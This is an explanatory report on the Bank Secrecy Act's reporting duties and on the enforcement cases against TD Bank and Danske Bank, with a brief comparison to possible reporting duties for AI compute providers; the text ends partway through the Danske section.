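# Enforcement against TD Bank, Binance and Danske Bank, and what it implies for reporting by cloud providers

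## How the law makes firms keep records and report on customers

Anti-money-laundering law requires banks and certain other businesses to find out who their customers are, keep records of what those customers do with their money, and tell the government when something looks suspicious. These private firms therefore monitor their own customers on the government's behalf. In the United States the main statute is the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), which Congress passed in 1970 and has amended several times since. Three large enforcement cases concern firms that met these duties badly or not at all. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, settled with US authorities in 2024. Danske Bank, of Denmark, settled in 2022 over its branch in Estonia, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance settled in 2023.

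### Why states use deputies

A bank has information about its customers that a government would have to work hard to get, because it opens their accounts, takes in their cash and records their payments. To collect this information itself, a state would have to put its own officials or software between people and their money, which would be expensive and would place everyone's finances in government hands. If the state uses banks as deputies instead, it receives reports on transactions that meet certain criteria, and the other records stay with the bank unless an authority asks for them.

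The classic treatment of the idea is *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986), an article about when the law should penalise people who did not commit a wrong but could have prevented it. Kraakman's gatekeeper is a private party who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, such as an accountant who will not certify a company's books. Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers from whistleblowers, who tell the authorities. The BSA makes a bank both, since the bank can turn a customer away and must also report. The reporting duty is harder to check from outside, because a customer will notice a closed account but nobody outside the bank will notice a report that the bank never wrote.

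Kraakman's examples were mostly professionals with a peripheral role in a deal. More recently, US agencies have given policing duties to the largest companies in the economy. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, traced this development through technology, banking, oil and pharmaceuticals. The Federal Trade Commission sued Google and Amazon to make them monitor third parties for privacy violations and for in-app purchases by children. Van Loo argues that these "enforcer-firms" have more leverage than auditors. A company can replace an auditor it dislikes, but an enforcer-firm is usually the client, or at least a crucial partner, of the businesses it polices, and can seriously damage them by walking away. Agencies can also supervise a big firm they already regulate more easily than a new class of auditors. Van Loo does not endorse the model, which is too new for firm conclusions and, if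 poorly designed, could create a large area of unaccountable authority.

A bank that reports on its depositors only partly fits Van Loo's description of an enforcer-firm. It can close an account, which is a heavy sanction for a business that needs to move money. But depositors are the bank's paying customers, so it loses income whenever it turns one away, and each investigator it hires adds to its costs. Its incentives therefore look much like those of the auditor, whom Van Loo contrasts with the enforcer-firm.

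### What the Bank Secrecy Act requires

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, runs the BSA on the Treasury's behalf. It writes the detailed rules, receives the reports and fines firms that break the law. The programme rules also cover many businesses other than banks. FinCEN's (2026) proposal to rewrite them lists eleven kinds of business, including casinos, securities brokers, insurance companies, dealers in precious metals and money services businesses. The last category includes firms that transmit money, and US authorities placed Binance in it. In July 2025 Congress extended the BSA to issuers of stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency.

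A bank's first duty is to run an anti-money-laundering programme, which has five parts:

1. internal policies, procedures and controls;
2. a designated person in charge of day-to-day compliance;
3. continuing training for staff;
4. independent testing of the programme;
5. risk-based customer due diligence, meaning that the bank works out what a customer's account is for, builds a risk profile from that, and monitors the account for activity that does not fit.

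Congress named the first four in 1992 and made programmes mandatory in 2001; FinCEN added the fifth by a rule of 2016.

A bank must also file a currency transaction report (CTR) on any cash transaction of more than $10,000, and it must add up smaller transactions that together pass that sum. *Filing of reports*, in the government's online Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), gives the bank 15 days after the transaction to file. The form has to identify the person who brought in the cash as well as the account holder. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, the account of its own conduct that TD Bank admitted when it pleaded guilty, explains that CTRs are meant to leave a paper trail from which investigators can reconstruct who moved the money and for whom. Deciding whether to file takes no judgement, because the only test is whether the cash came to more than $10,000,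 so anyone with the bank's cash records could check whether the reports match.

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is different because the bank has to form a view. Under the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of three things: that the money comes from crime or someone is disguising its source, that the transaction is designed to evade the BSA, or that the transaction has no business or apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer. The third ground applies only if the bank knows of no reasonable explanation for the transaction. The eCFR's *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions* generally sets the threshold at $2,000 for those businesses and adds a fourth ground, use of the business to facilitate crime. Because of the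 words "reason to suspect", the duty to file also covers a bank that had the telling facts but drew no conclusion from them.

A firm must file a SAR within 30 days of first detecting facts that may call for a report. A bank that has not identified a suspect gets another 30 days, and one that discovers a laundering scheme in progress must telephone law enforcement at once. If a bank never looks at a transaction, it detects nothing and the 30 days never begin, so the law has to rely on the programme duty and on "reason to suspect" instead.

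SARs are also confidential. A bank may not even reveal that one exists, and the law protects the bank from liability to the customer for filing it. There is good reason for this secrecy, since a launderer who learns of a report will move the money, but it means that only the authorities can tell whether a bank is filing, not its customers, journalists or shareholders.

Some of these thresholds may change. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told lawmakers the department was working on higher thresholds for both reports, which would take some account of how long a bank has known the customer. In July, members of both parties had pressed FinCEN's director on the $10,000 figure, which dates from 1970, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026).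 On November 17 FinCEN also proposed changes to customer due diligence, which the federal deposit insurer welcomed as giving banks more flexibility (FDIC, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) notes that the threshold is lower in parts of Texas and New Mexico near the border, where an order that runs to March 2027 requires money services businesses to file CTRs on cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

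### Six steps to a faithful report

Six things have to go right for a government to learn about a suspicious customer from a firm required to report, and the weakest of them limits how good the report can be.

| Step | Bank example |
| --- | --- |
| Made | A teller takes down the name of the person handing over $12,000 in cash. |
| Kept | The bank still has that entry four years later. |
| Examined | Monitoring software tests the deposit against its rules and raises an alert. |
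| Judged | An analyst reads the alert and decides whether the deposit is suspicious. |
| Filed | The bank sends FinCEN a SAR within 30 days. |
| Produced on request | An investigator asks for the papers behind the SAR, and the bank hands over all of them. |

The eCFR's *Records Required To Be Maintained By Banks* requires banks to keep records of any funds transfer of $3,000 or more. If a firm's ordinary business produces no record of a transaction that the rules cover, the firm must create one. The eCFR generally requires firms to keep records for five years, in a form they can retrieve within a reasonable time. The Department of Justice takes the position that a bank of TD's size needs automated transaction monitoring, which is software that checks transactions against a set of rules, called scenarios, and raises an alert when one matches. Staff then decide whether the alert warrants an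 investigation or a SAR.

The last step can fail even when a regulator is already asking questions. In July 2026 the Swedish bank Swedbank agreed to pay $50 million to New York's financial regulator for withholding information about its dealings with Mossack Fonseca, the law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak. Morrison Foerster point out that the penalty was for the bank's lack of candour and not for any laundering. (The case arose under New York banking law, not the BSA.)

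These failures differ in how much evidence they leave. If an analyst wrongly dismisses an alert, the alert remains on file and a reviewer can reassess it. If the bank files a report late, the date on the form shows the delay. A coverage gap, meaning activity that the monitoring software never examines, produces no alert, so a reviewer who samples alerts will not find it. Finding it requires comparing the full list of transactions with those the software examined. A record that nobody made is even harder to detect, because any evidence would have to come from outside the firm.

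### Who checks the deputy

The first check on a bank is independent testing, one of the five parts of the programme. Bank staff or an outside party may do it, so in practice the testers are internal auditors, consultants or both, all paid by the bank. Government examiners provide the second check, and for national banks they work for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank describes how the OCC regularly examines banks and issues reports on how well they comply with the BSA. FinCEN can impose civil penalties, and the Department of Justice can prosecute.

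Auditors and examiners work largely from what the bank shows them, which is the weak point of the system. The law article *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers* calls this the "monitoring paradox", in which the inside position that lets a gatekeeper spot wrongdoing also lets it neglect its duties without the government noticing. The article is about immigration enforcement, and it proposes having other private parties watch the gatekeeper. Prosecutors are somewhat better placed than auditors and examiners because they can also investigate the criminals. Some of the facts that TD Bank admitted were ones that investigators had obtained from third parties and then described to the bank. But prosecutors tend to get involved only after the money has moved.

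The government may soon use its powers more selectively. Under rules that FinCEN and the banking agencies proposed in 2026, a bank with a properly established programme would face enforcement action only for significant or systemic failures, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*. Bank supervisors would also have to notify and consult FinCEN on significant actions (FinCEN, 2026). In late October Morrison Foerster still described the new programme rules as proposals. The failures at TD Bank, Binance and Danske Bank would probably all count as systemic, so the change would matter more for small lapses, which are sometimes the first sign of a large one.

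### What "willful" means, and what a settlement proves

The word "willful" appears throughout BSA settlements, but in a civil case it does not necessarily mean that the firm intended to break the law. In August 2026, for example, FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, its largest penalty against a broker under the act. As FinCEN explains in a footnote to the TD Bank order, the government has to show only reckless disregard or willful blindness, which means roughly that the firm ignored an obvious risk or took care not to find out. It does not have to show that the firm knew it was breaking the law or had a bad motive. TD Bank admitted to willfulness only in this civil sense. Criminal law usually requires more, typically knowledge that the conduct was unlawful. A civil finding that a bank "willfully" failed to report could therefore apply to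 a bank that lied to the government or to one that would not pay for enough staff, and readers need the facts of the case to tell which.

How reliable those facts are depends on which document they come from. In TD Bank's plea agreement, the bank and its US parent company stipulated that the statement of facts was "true and accurate" and acknowledged that the government would have proved it beyond a reasonable doubt at trial. In its consent order with FinCEN, a settlement with a regulator, the bank admitted only what it had already admitted in the plea and neither admitted nor denied the rest. Anything that appears only in the order is therefore a finding by an agency that investigated and could demand the bank's documents. Such a finding carries considerable weight, but the bank has not admitted it and no court has tested it.

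A plea is strong evidence that the conduct it describes happened, but weak evidence that there was no other misconduct. Lawyers for the two sides negotiate the text and the period it covers, and they include the conduct that supports the charges. TD Bank's statement of facts runs from January 2014 to October 2023, while FinCEN's order covers 2012 to May 2024. The senior managers in the statement appear as "Individual-1" and so on, and they did not sign it.

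The same question now arises for compute providers, the firms that rent developers the processors used to train AI models, because some proposals would have them record and report their customers' largest training runs. Like a bank, a compute provider already measures what its customers use and earns its revenue from them. A government that relied on its reports would see mostly what the provider chose to record and report.

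## TD Bank: transactions the bank never checked

TD Bank is the US arm of Toronto-Dominion Bank, Canada's second-largest bank. On October 10, 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, file inaccurate currency transaction reports (CTRs) and launder money. Its US parent company pleaded guilty to related charges the same day. TD Bank was the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, according to the Department of Justice's case summary, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*

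In the statement of facts it agreed with the Department of Justice, TD admitted the facts that matter most. Its software examined only a small share of its transactions, and its rules for the payment service Zelle could hardly ever raise an alert. It filed hundreds of CTRs without naming the man who brought in the cash, and it told examiners about monitoring that it had put on hold. TD neither admitted nor denied the findings that appear only in FinCEN's order, which cover the size of the alert backlog, the number of late SARs, the customers without a risk rating and what executives learned in 2023.

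### The coverage gap

TD installed its monitoring software in 2008. FinCEN found that the bank used some of the vendor's ready-made scenarios without checking whether they suited its products. TD limited what the software examined from the start, and after about 2011 it excluded three large categories entirely or almost entirely: domestic ACH transfers, most cheques, and all transfers between accounts at TD. The automated clearing house (ACH) network carries wages, bill payments and many other transfers between US banks.

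TD admitted to the Department of Justice that its monitoring software skipped 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion between January 1, 2018 and April 12, 2024. That was 92% of the bank's transactions by number and 74% by value. The department's case summary gives the 92% and the $18.3 trillion together but omits the 74%, so a reader could easily conclude that 92% of the money went unexamined. The admitted figures imply that the software examined about 1.3 billion transactions worth about $6.4 trillion. The average examined transaction was therefore about $5,000 and the average skipped one about $1,250, so the monitoring was weighted towards larger payments.

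Most of the $18.3 trillion in transactions that TD did not monitor was surely innocent. It included ACH transfers, such as salary payments, and the statement of facts describes the unmonitored activity as a mix of lower and higher risk. Prosecutors tied three networks to at least $671 million in laundering, a tiny fraction of the total. How much more was laundered through unmonitored transactions is unknown, because they raised no alerts from which to count suspicious cases.

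In 2012 TD raised its risk rating for domestic ACH to "medium", largely because nobody was monitoring it. Compliance staff proposed monitoring scenarios for it, but an executive rejected them. Another employee tried to get both cheques and ACH monitored in 2019 and 2020, also without success. TD admitted that some senior compliance leaders knew that ACH and cheques went unmonitored. FinCEN found no evidence that anyone had told the bank's top executives or its boards until late in the period.

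In 2017 an internal TD assessment of the software's coverage correctly recorded "no active ACH monitoring" for domestic transfers. Later assessments obscured the problem by listing ACH as covered, although the software examined only international ACH transfers, a small part of the total. FinCEN blames the error on the bank's failure to test which types of transaction reached the software.

TD did not look into this until 2023, when it was preparing to replace the software. In a five-and-a-half-month test period, the new system would have examined roughly $1 trillion more in wire transfers than the old one. By February 2024, according to FinCEN, executives had seen at least four presentations on the difference, one of which put it at $220 billion a month. They did not tell regulators or add temporary controls. The bank started to act only after a regulator learned of the gaps. TD then told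 the regulator that it had historically rated ACH as low risk. It could not find any analysis to support this, and the claim is inconsistent with the "medium" rating that it later admitted.

In July 2023 TD discovered that it had labelled some international wires as domestic, so its monitoring scenarios for high-risk countries missed them. The error affected about 7% of outgoing international wires in June 2023, and the bank thought it might be ten years old.

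### Zelle: a rule that could hardly raise an alert

Adding a product to the monitoring software does not help much if the thresholds are wrong. In April 2017, TD began offering personal customers Zelle, which lets people send each other money from their phones. Customers moved more than $75 billion through it, in about 300 million payments by FinCEN's count, or around $250 each. TD admitted that it screened no Zelle activity until March 2020, although FinCEN describes some earlier screening under scenarios for debit cards. In August 2020, the bank added Zelle to two scenarios it had designed for wire transfers, which tend to be larger and less frequent.

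Those scenarios raised an alert when a personal account received more than $10,000, or sent more than $9,000, within five days. But TD capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days, so a customer could never reach the incoming threshold through Zelle alone. To reach the outgoing threshold, a customer would have to use more than nine-tenths of the 30-day cap within five days. Because TD also had a daily limit of $2,500, this would take transfers on at least four of those days. Someone who sent $2,000 every Monday would move $104,000 in a year while staying within the cap and far below the alert threshold. According to the Department of Justice's statement of facts, the scenarios captured activity that "effectively could not occur through Zelle".

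Compliance staff pointed this out in October 2020, when they asked for a scenario to catch many small Zelle payments in quick succession, a possible sign of terrorist financing. FinCEN found that the analysis took over a year and that managers then declined to go ahead, calling new scenarios "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required. In the meantime, an analyst investigating suspected human trafficking found that many of the accounts used Zelle or similar services. The software had not flagged any of them, and the case came to light only because a TD employee reported it manually. TD introduced the scenario in February 2023, when it already knew that regulators and law enforcement were scrutinising its programme.

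TD had no dedicated monitoring scenario for more than $100 billion in payments through competing services such as Venmo and PayPal. It never created the transaction codes that would have let the software recognise them.

### Scenarios switched off, thresholds untested

In about 2011 TD switched off several scenarios that flagged large cash activity by businesses. It intended to test them, adjust the thresholds and switch them back on, but left them off until late 2022. Two laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars in cash through the bank during that time. TD admitted that one of these scenarios would have raised about 161 alerts on one network's main account and another 271 on business accounts belonging to the other.

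According to the Department of Justice, TD added no scenarios between 2014 and late 2022 and removed at least nine. FinCEN mentions a dozen new ones between 2013 and 2015, so the two accounts differ slightly on when TD stopped adding them. The gap is partly explained by software work, because TD paused changes to scenarios while it upgraded the system and again while it replaced it. The upgrade was under way from late 2016 and was due to finish in October 2017, but it took until December 2019. TD then decided to replace the system, and the new one began to go live only in August 2024. TD could have used manual checks in the meantime, but it admitted that it set up no effective ones.

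The bank also, in practice, stopped testing whether its thresholds were set correctly. To test a threshold, staff sample transactions just below it and check whether any should have led to a SAR. If many should have, the threshold is too high. In February 2018 another US bank settled with the Department of Justice over failures that included abandoning this kind of testing. TD's BSA officer, the executive in charge of day-to-day compliance, told an internal committee that TD did "a lot of analysis" below each threshold. By then TD had in practice stopped doing so, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested only one of its roughly 40 US scenarios.

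Almost all of the few changes TD made reduced the number of alerts. For example, the bank kept an up-to-date list of high-risk countries but monitored only a subset that it had last updated in 2013. Managers then approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alarms. FinCEN points out that this allowed staff to remove a country from the list but not to add one.

### The "flat cost paradigm"

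TD's senior executives expected every department, including compliance, to keep its budget level from year to year, a policy the bank called the "flat cost paradigm". According to the Department of Justice's statement of facts, TD spent less on US anti-money-laundering work in its 2021 financial year than in 2018, while the bank's profits rose by about 26%. The global head of anti-money-laundering, who worked for the Canadian parent and approved the US budget, wrote in 2019 of a "historical underspend". Yet both this executive and the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) officer listed staying within flat costs as an achievement in their self-assessments. FinCEN found that TD knowingly spent an order of magnitude less than its peers.

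TD had too few staff to review the alerts that its software did raise. According to FinCEN, more than 70,000 alerts were waiting for review in 2018, and staff dealt with fewer than 60% of alerts on time. When a senior executive expressed concern in 2019, the global head responded in part by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". TD cleared the backlog in 2020, after hiring more permanent staff and paying overtime. During the periods of backlog, the bank filed more than 6,000 SARs late, covering over $500 million in suspicious activity.

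Similar shortages limited what the bank knew about its customers. In September 2019 executives on a risk committee learned that TD had never given 1.6 million customers a risk rating. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk. The committee recommended against a special effort to rate them, partly because it would compete with other projects. Its members also discussed the need to "align on messaging to regulators", according to FinCEN.

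TD was also slow to close the accounts of customers it had decided to drop. For much of the period, one employee handled thousands of closure requests a year. From 2018 to 2021, the process took nearly four months on average, and TD admitted that these customers put through another $5.16 billion before their accounts were closed.

FinCEN also criticises TD's reporting lines. The technology manager responsible for the monitoring software answered to the global head and not to the BSA officer, who believed that US compliance technology was outside her supervision. TD had therefore named someone to run its programme, as the law requires, without giving her control of the programme's main tool. TD's managers also repeatedly postponed the projects that would have closed the gaps, because those projects needed staff and money.

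### Da Ying Sze and the CTRs without his name

Da Ying Sze, known to branch staff as "David", ran a money-laundering business from New York that handled more than $653 million. From January 2018 to February 2021 his network moved about $474 million of it through TD. He deposited large amounts of cash at branches, sometimes over $1 million in a day, into accounts that other people had opened in their own names or for shell companies. The network then moved the money on by wire or by official cheque, which is drawn on the bank's own funds. Sze told investigators that he had tried many banks and that TD had by far the most permissive rules.

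Branch staff could see what was going on. On July 21, 2020, a security camera photographed Sze at the counter of a Manhattan branch during a $372,000 cash transaction, while the account holder sat behind him and took no part. In February 2021, one employee asked how the network's purchases could not be money laundering, and a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Sze gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards so that they would keep processing his transactions.

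Some employees did report him, through internal forms called unusual transaction referrals, which branches send to the compliance department. But the team that read the forms was understaffed and tried to reduce the number coming in. In August 2020 a manager approved a procedure that let the team tell branches to stop sending referrals about a customer they had already reported, unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank was comfortable with the activity. Meanwhile the BSA officer was receiving regular reports that flagged companies in the network for their extraordinary purchases of official cheques. She told investigators that she had not read them carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too, but she was the only recipient. FinCEN found that her only comment was a request to receive the report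 quarterly instead of monthly.

CTRs should have been the simplest part. TD filed the forms, but its system filled in the account holder's details in advance, and employees regularly failed to add the name of the person who had brought in the cash. The Department of Justice counted 564 CTRs between June 2019 and February 2021, covering $412.9 million, that did not identify Sze as the person conducting the transaction. Only 20 mentioned him at all. Even the form for the transaction in the photograph listed the account holders as acting for themselves.

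Checking cash records against filed reports would have missed the errors, because TD had filed a report for each of these 564 transactions and the amount was not the problem. Someone would have had to compare the form with an outside source, such as camera footage or the teller's memory. According to FinCEN, the errors led investigators to spend time on the wrong people. FinCEN also found that TD had filed more than 4,000 CTRs late, partly because the bank had no way to track all its cash transactions and compare the reports it should have filed with those it did.

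TD eventually filed SARs covering about 70% of the network's suspicious activity. The statement of facts says that these reports left Sze out, but FinCEN counted six that named him as a subject, covering less than 10% of his activity. Either way, the reports were of little help in finding him. After law enforcement told TD directly that Sze was behind the transactions, the bank waited almost two years before correcting any of the SARs.

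### Shell companies and bribed employees

In March 2021, soon after Sze's deposits stopped, another network began using TD. It claimed to deal wholesale in gold, diamonds and jewellery, and it moved about $123 million through accounts held by at least five shell companies. The main account took in over $122 million in cash without triggering an automated alert. TD had switched off the scenario for large business deposits, and its scenarios for money that leaves soon after it arrives did not cover transfers between TD accounts. Branch staff sent in two referrals, but TD filed no SAR until law enforcement alerted it to the companies in April 2022. By then, the companies had moved nearly $120 million.

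FinCEN describes what appears to be the same group of companies, which it calls "Customer Group A". It reports that another bank had closed the group's accounts within a month of opening them. TD's sales staff were nervous about the volume of cash but recognised that it made the group lucrative, and the bank waived some of the group's fees. When alerts on the group did come in, investigators closed those in which the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels", reasoning that jewellers trade with one another.

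The third scheme relied on five branch employees in New Jersey and Florida, who opened accounts for people moving money to Colombia, where others withdrew it from cash machines. The employees took bribes of $50 to $2,500 per account, and some received them through Zelle in their own TD accounts. One opened an account while the branch was closed. TD allowed up to 15 debit cards per business account, but its systems did not enforce the limit, and some accounts had more than 50. Customers of these five employees moved more than $39 million to Colombia through 194,940 withdrawals.

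TD's own analysts had described the pattern well before then. In 2019 they examined 74 accounts that were sending money to Colombia and advised the bank to train branches, find similar accounts and investigate possible "inside jobs". The BSA officer and other senior compliance executives received versions of the analysis. TD acted on none of the recommendations for the next 18 months because of the staff they would require and their effect on what executives called the "customer experience". Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts grew from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. TD reported many of the customers involved, but it did not discover the employees' part in the scheme until law enforcement arrested one of them in October 2023. It then helped identify the other four.

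### What examiners knew, and what TD told them

In September 2013 the OCC and FinCEN had already imposed a combined penalty of $37.5 million on TD for failing to report on time about $900 million in suspicious activity linked to a Ponzi scheme run by Scott Rothstein, a Florida lawyer. The software had raised numerous alerts, but poorly trained staff had failed to act on them. The OCC also told TD to write procedures for developing new scenarios when risks changed. TD's internal auditors found in 2020 that it still had no such procedure, and the finding was still open in 2021.

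The OCC knew for years that TD's monitoring was weak. In 2015 it instructed the bank to monitor high-risk customers more closely, because the bank applied the same scenarios and thresholds to them as to everyone else. In 2018 it found the bank's compliance technology insufficient and linked delays in it to nearly all of the programme's outstanding problems. Three outside consultants criticised aspects of the monitoring between 2018 and 2021. According to the Department of Justice, TD's boards heard about some of the regulators' concerns and about the auditors' findings. But neither the statement of facts nor FinCEN's order mentions an examiner finding the coverage gap itself before the bank's own comparison in 2023.

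Some of what TD told the OCC was wrong or misleading. TD began work on the scenarios for high-risk customers in 2016, stopped in October for lack of resources, resumed briefly in early 2017, then stopped again, partly because of cost. Compliance leaders told the OCC at its 2017, 2018 and 2019 examinations that the scenarios were in development, but TD never put them into use. In July 2021 executives told the OCC that the bank had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle, meaning the two wire-transfer scenarios. This was literally true, but it gave an examiner no reason to suspect that those scenarios could hardly ever raise an alert. FinCEN says that TD repeatedly cited these scenarios to at least one regulator without describing their parameters.

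The charges do not allege that anyone lied to examiners, and people in different parts of a large bank may have believed that a stalled project was still under way. It is also fair to ask why the OCC accepted "in development" for three years as the status of something it had ordered. An examiner who had asked for both the Zelle thresholds and the Zelle limits could have found the flaw with simple arithmetic.

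Internal testing was no more effective. FinCEN found that TD's auditors checked whether controls existed but not whether staff used them properly, and that reports to the audit committee generally failed to highlight BSA problems. In one case, a senior manager asked that a strategy document describe the monitoring system in a more "positive" light.

### How investigators reached the bank

FinCEN states that its investigation did not result from anything TD disclosed. Neither FinCEN nor the Department of Justice explains what prompted the inquiries, but the timeline suggests that investigators came to the bank through its customers. Sze pleaded guilty in February 2022, more than two and a half years before TD did. Law enforcement raised the jewellery companies with the bank in April 2022, and the first employee was arrested in October 2023. In all three schemes, law enforcement learned things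 about people using TD that the bank had not reported or had reported badly.

Investigating launderers can expose a bank that fails to report them, but only if the launderers have already attracted attention for some other reason. Such an investigation would not have shown how little of TD's activity the software covered. Finding that out required examining the bank's own systems.

### Penalties and obligations

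TD agreed to pay four authorities. FinCEN counted $543 million that the bank was paying to the Department of Justice and the OCC toward its own penalty.

| Authority | Penalty | Payable after FinCEN's credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Justice, fine | $1,434.5 million | $1,434.5 million |
| Department of Justice, forfeiture | $452.4 million | $452.4 million |
| FinCEN | $1,300 million | $757 million |
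| OCC | $450 million | $450 million |
| Federal Reserve | $123.5 million | $123.5 million |

The right-hand column adds up to about $3.22 billion, but the usual total is about $3.1 billion. A further credit between authorities probably explains the difference, since counting the Federal Reserve's $123.5 million only once gives the lower figure.

A restriction on growth may matter more to TD than the money it must pay. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) caps the total assets of TD's two US banks, averaged over two quarters, at their level on September 30, 2024. The cap stays until TD has met all of the order's requirements and the OCC ends it. If TD misses the agreed deadline, the OCC can make it cut assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year of delay. TD also needs the OCC's written clearance to open a branch or enter a new market. To address the flat budget, the board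 must certify that remediation has enough resources before the bank pays a dividend.

TD must also accept and pay for two independent monitors. One reports to the Department of Justice for three years and the other to FinCEN for four, and the authorities can extend both terms. The Justice Department's monitor has access to the bank's documents, staff and premises, and carries out at least three reviews. If senior managers appear to be involved in misconduct, or someone appears to be obstructing a regulator, the monitor should normally tell prosecutors without telling the bank. Under the agreement, the monitor need not examine every line of business and may rely on the bank's internal audits if they seem trustworthy. In the plea agreement, TD also agreed to test its thresholds regularly and to review what its transaction monitoring leaves out.

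The lookback covers transactions from 2018 until the new software is fully in place. A consultant hired by TD and supervised by the FinCEN monitor has to identify those that should have led to a SAR. The transactions include Zelle payments, transfers that fit the Colombian pattern and transactions that fell into the coverage gap. The consultant's report is due by April 2027, and TD then has 90 days, with one automatic extension of 60, to file the missing SARs. Some will reach investigators about nine years after the transactions. TD also has a financial reason to fear a thorough review, since a separate OCC *Consent Order* (2024), which imposed the $450 million penalty, leaves the agency free to fine the bank again on the basis of a lookback. It therefore matters that FinCEN and its monitor can change the scope of the review and require TD to file a SAR.

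FinCEN praised TD's cooperation, citing its well-organised documents and detailed presentations, but said the bank had "materially undermined" that cooperation by failing to disclose promptly that some problems were continuing. By May 2024 TD had nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in six months, though FinCEN noted that the serious effort began only once the bank was under investigation.

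### Where TD stands in December 2026

TD expects to complete its planned corrections during 2027. Chief executive Raymond Chun said on December 3, 2026, that the bank was shifting its attention to checking that the changes work and will last, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). Leo Salom, who runs the US business, said the programme was much stronger than a year earlier, with better data and technology. TD spent $561 million on US remediation in 2026 and expects to spend $350 million to $400 million in 2027.

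The asset cap should therefore still be in force, because the OCC's order keeps it in place until TD has met every requirement. Neither monitor's normal term has run out, since the settlement is only a little over two years old. Even so, according to *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (Place, 2026), the US business's quarterly profits were growing rapidly in August. That month, TD also repeated its plan to open 100 new US branches, which it hopes to do by the end of 2028 if regulators approve.

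In July 2026, two former mid-level TD employees received US prison sentences for helping to move nearly half a billion dollars through TD accounts, according to *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme* (Ni, 2026). That sum is close to what Sze's network moved. The plea agreements do not charge the executives who ran the compliance programme. TD removed the BSA officer in May 2023, and the OCC kept the right to bring cases against individuals.

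TD's parent companies promised not to contradict the statement of facts in public, so it is hard to compare the bank's version of events with the government's. The monitors' assessments would be the best evidence of whether the new programme works, but the Department of Justice's agreement keeps its monitor's reports confidential unless prosecutors decide otherwise or the bank and the monitor agree to release them. TD plans to spend at least $160 million less on remediation next year, but outsiders cannot tell from this whether the bank is finishing the work or has started to economise on it again.

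## Danske Bank: suspicious customers in Estonia and false assurances to US banks

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, pleaded guilty in New York on December 13, 2022 to conspiring to commit bank fraud. For nine years its operation in Estonia had moved money for customers in Russia and many other countries without finding out much about them. Danske's crime was misleading US banks that processed its dollar payments and had reporting duties of their own, whereas TD Bank's crimes mostly concerned its own monitoring and reports.

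The two long accounts of the case are the statement of facts that Danske admitted in its plea agreement with the Department of Justice and the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018) by Bruun & Hjejle, a Danish law firm that Danske's board had hired. The firm reviewed 12,000 documents and interviewed 49 people, but it did not call its inquiry impartial, because it also advised Danske on other matters.

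### The non-resident customers

In February 2007 Danske bought the Finnish bank Sampo for just over €4 billion. The purchase included a small Estonian bank, which Danske turned into a branch in 2008. One of that bank's predecessors had opened an office in Moscow in 1997, and it had long done business with customers who lived outside Estonia. Danske continued this business and called these customers the non-resident portfolio.

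The portfolio never had more than about 4,000 customers at a time, or 2% to 4% of the branch's total, but they accounted for some 40% of its payments by value. According to the Department of Justice, they brought in more than half of the branch's profits over its lifetime. Bruun & Hjejle report that the customers' share of the branch's annual profits before credit losses rose from 49% in 2007 to 99% in 2013. The customers paid the branch to move money and borrowed almost nothing from it.

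Many of these customers were shell companies, which have no real business and let their owners hold bank accounts without being named. Partnerships registered in the United Kingdom were a common form. Danske admitted that branch staff opened accounts for companies they knew to be shells, and sometimes set up the companies themselves for a "consulting fee". Representatives in Russia and elsewhere could open accounts without sending the paperwork to Estonia.

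A few customers were unregulated payment firms that moved money for their own clients, whom the branch could not identify. For ten of these firms, the branch traded Russian government bonds to get their clients' money abroad faster and more cheaply. An internal memo of October 2013 acknowledged that the branch did not fully know who those clients were. Bruun & Hjejle found that an earlier draft also said the arrangement could therefore be used for money laundering, and that a member of the branch's management had those words removed.

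### What the €200 billion and the $160 billion measure

The figure most often cited in the case, €200 billion, is Bruun & Hjejle's estimate of all the money that came into non-resident customers' accounts from outside and went out again between 2007 and 2015. They left out transfers between these customers to avoid counting the same money twice. The figure includes both innocent and criminal payments, so it is not an estimate of how much money was laundered.

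It is unknown how much of the €200 billion was suspicious. The investigators at Bruun & Hjejle gave about 15,000 customers risk scores and had examined the 6,200 or so with the worst scores by the time they published. They considered nearly all of these suspicious. Some 3,500 shared an address or other details that the investigators had identified as suspicious, and another 1,700 had payments that did not fit their publicly reported revenue. The 6,200 customers accounted for most of the €200 billion, and the investigators expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious. But they had assessed customers, not individual payments, and a suspicious customer can also make legitimate payments. Their findings also may not hold for the other 8,800 customers, who had shown fewer signs of risk.

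Suspicion isn't enough to prove laundering, because someone has to show that the money came from a crime. A bank in the middle of a chain of payments may see only who sent the money to its customer and who received it next. Danske, however, concluded from public information that its branch had moved billions of dollars linked to laundering and other criminal schemes through US banks, and it admitted this in its plea.

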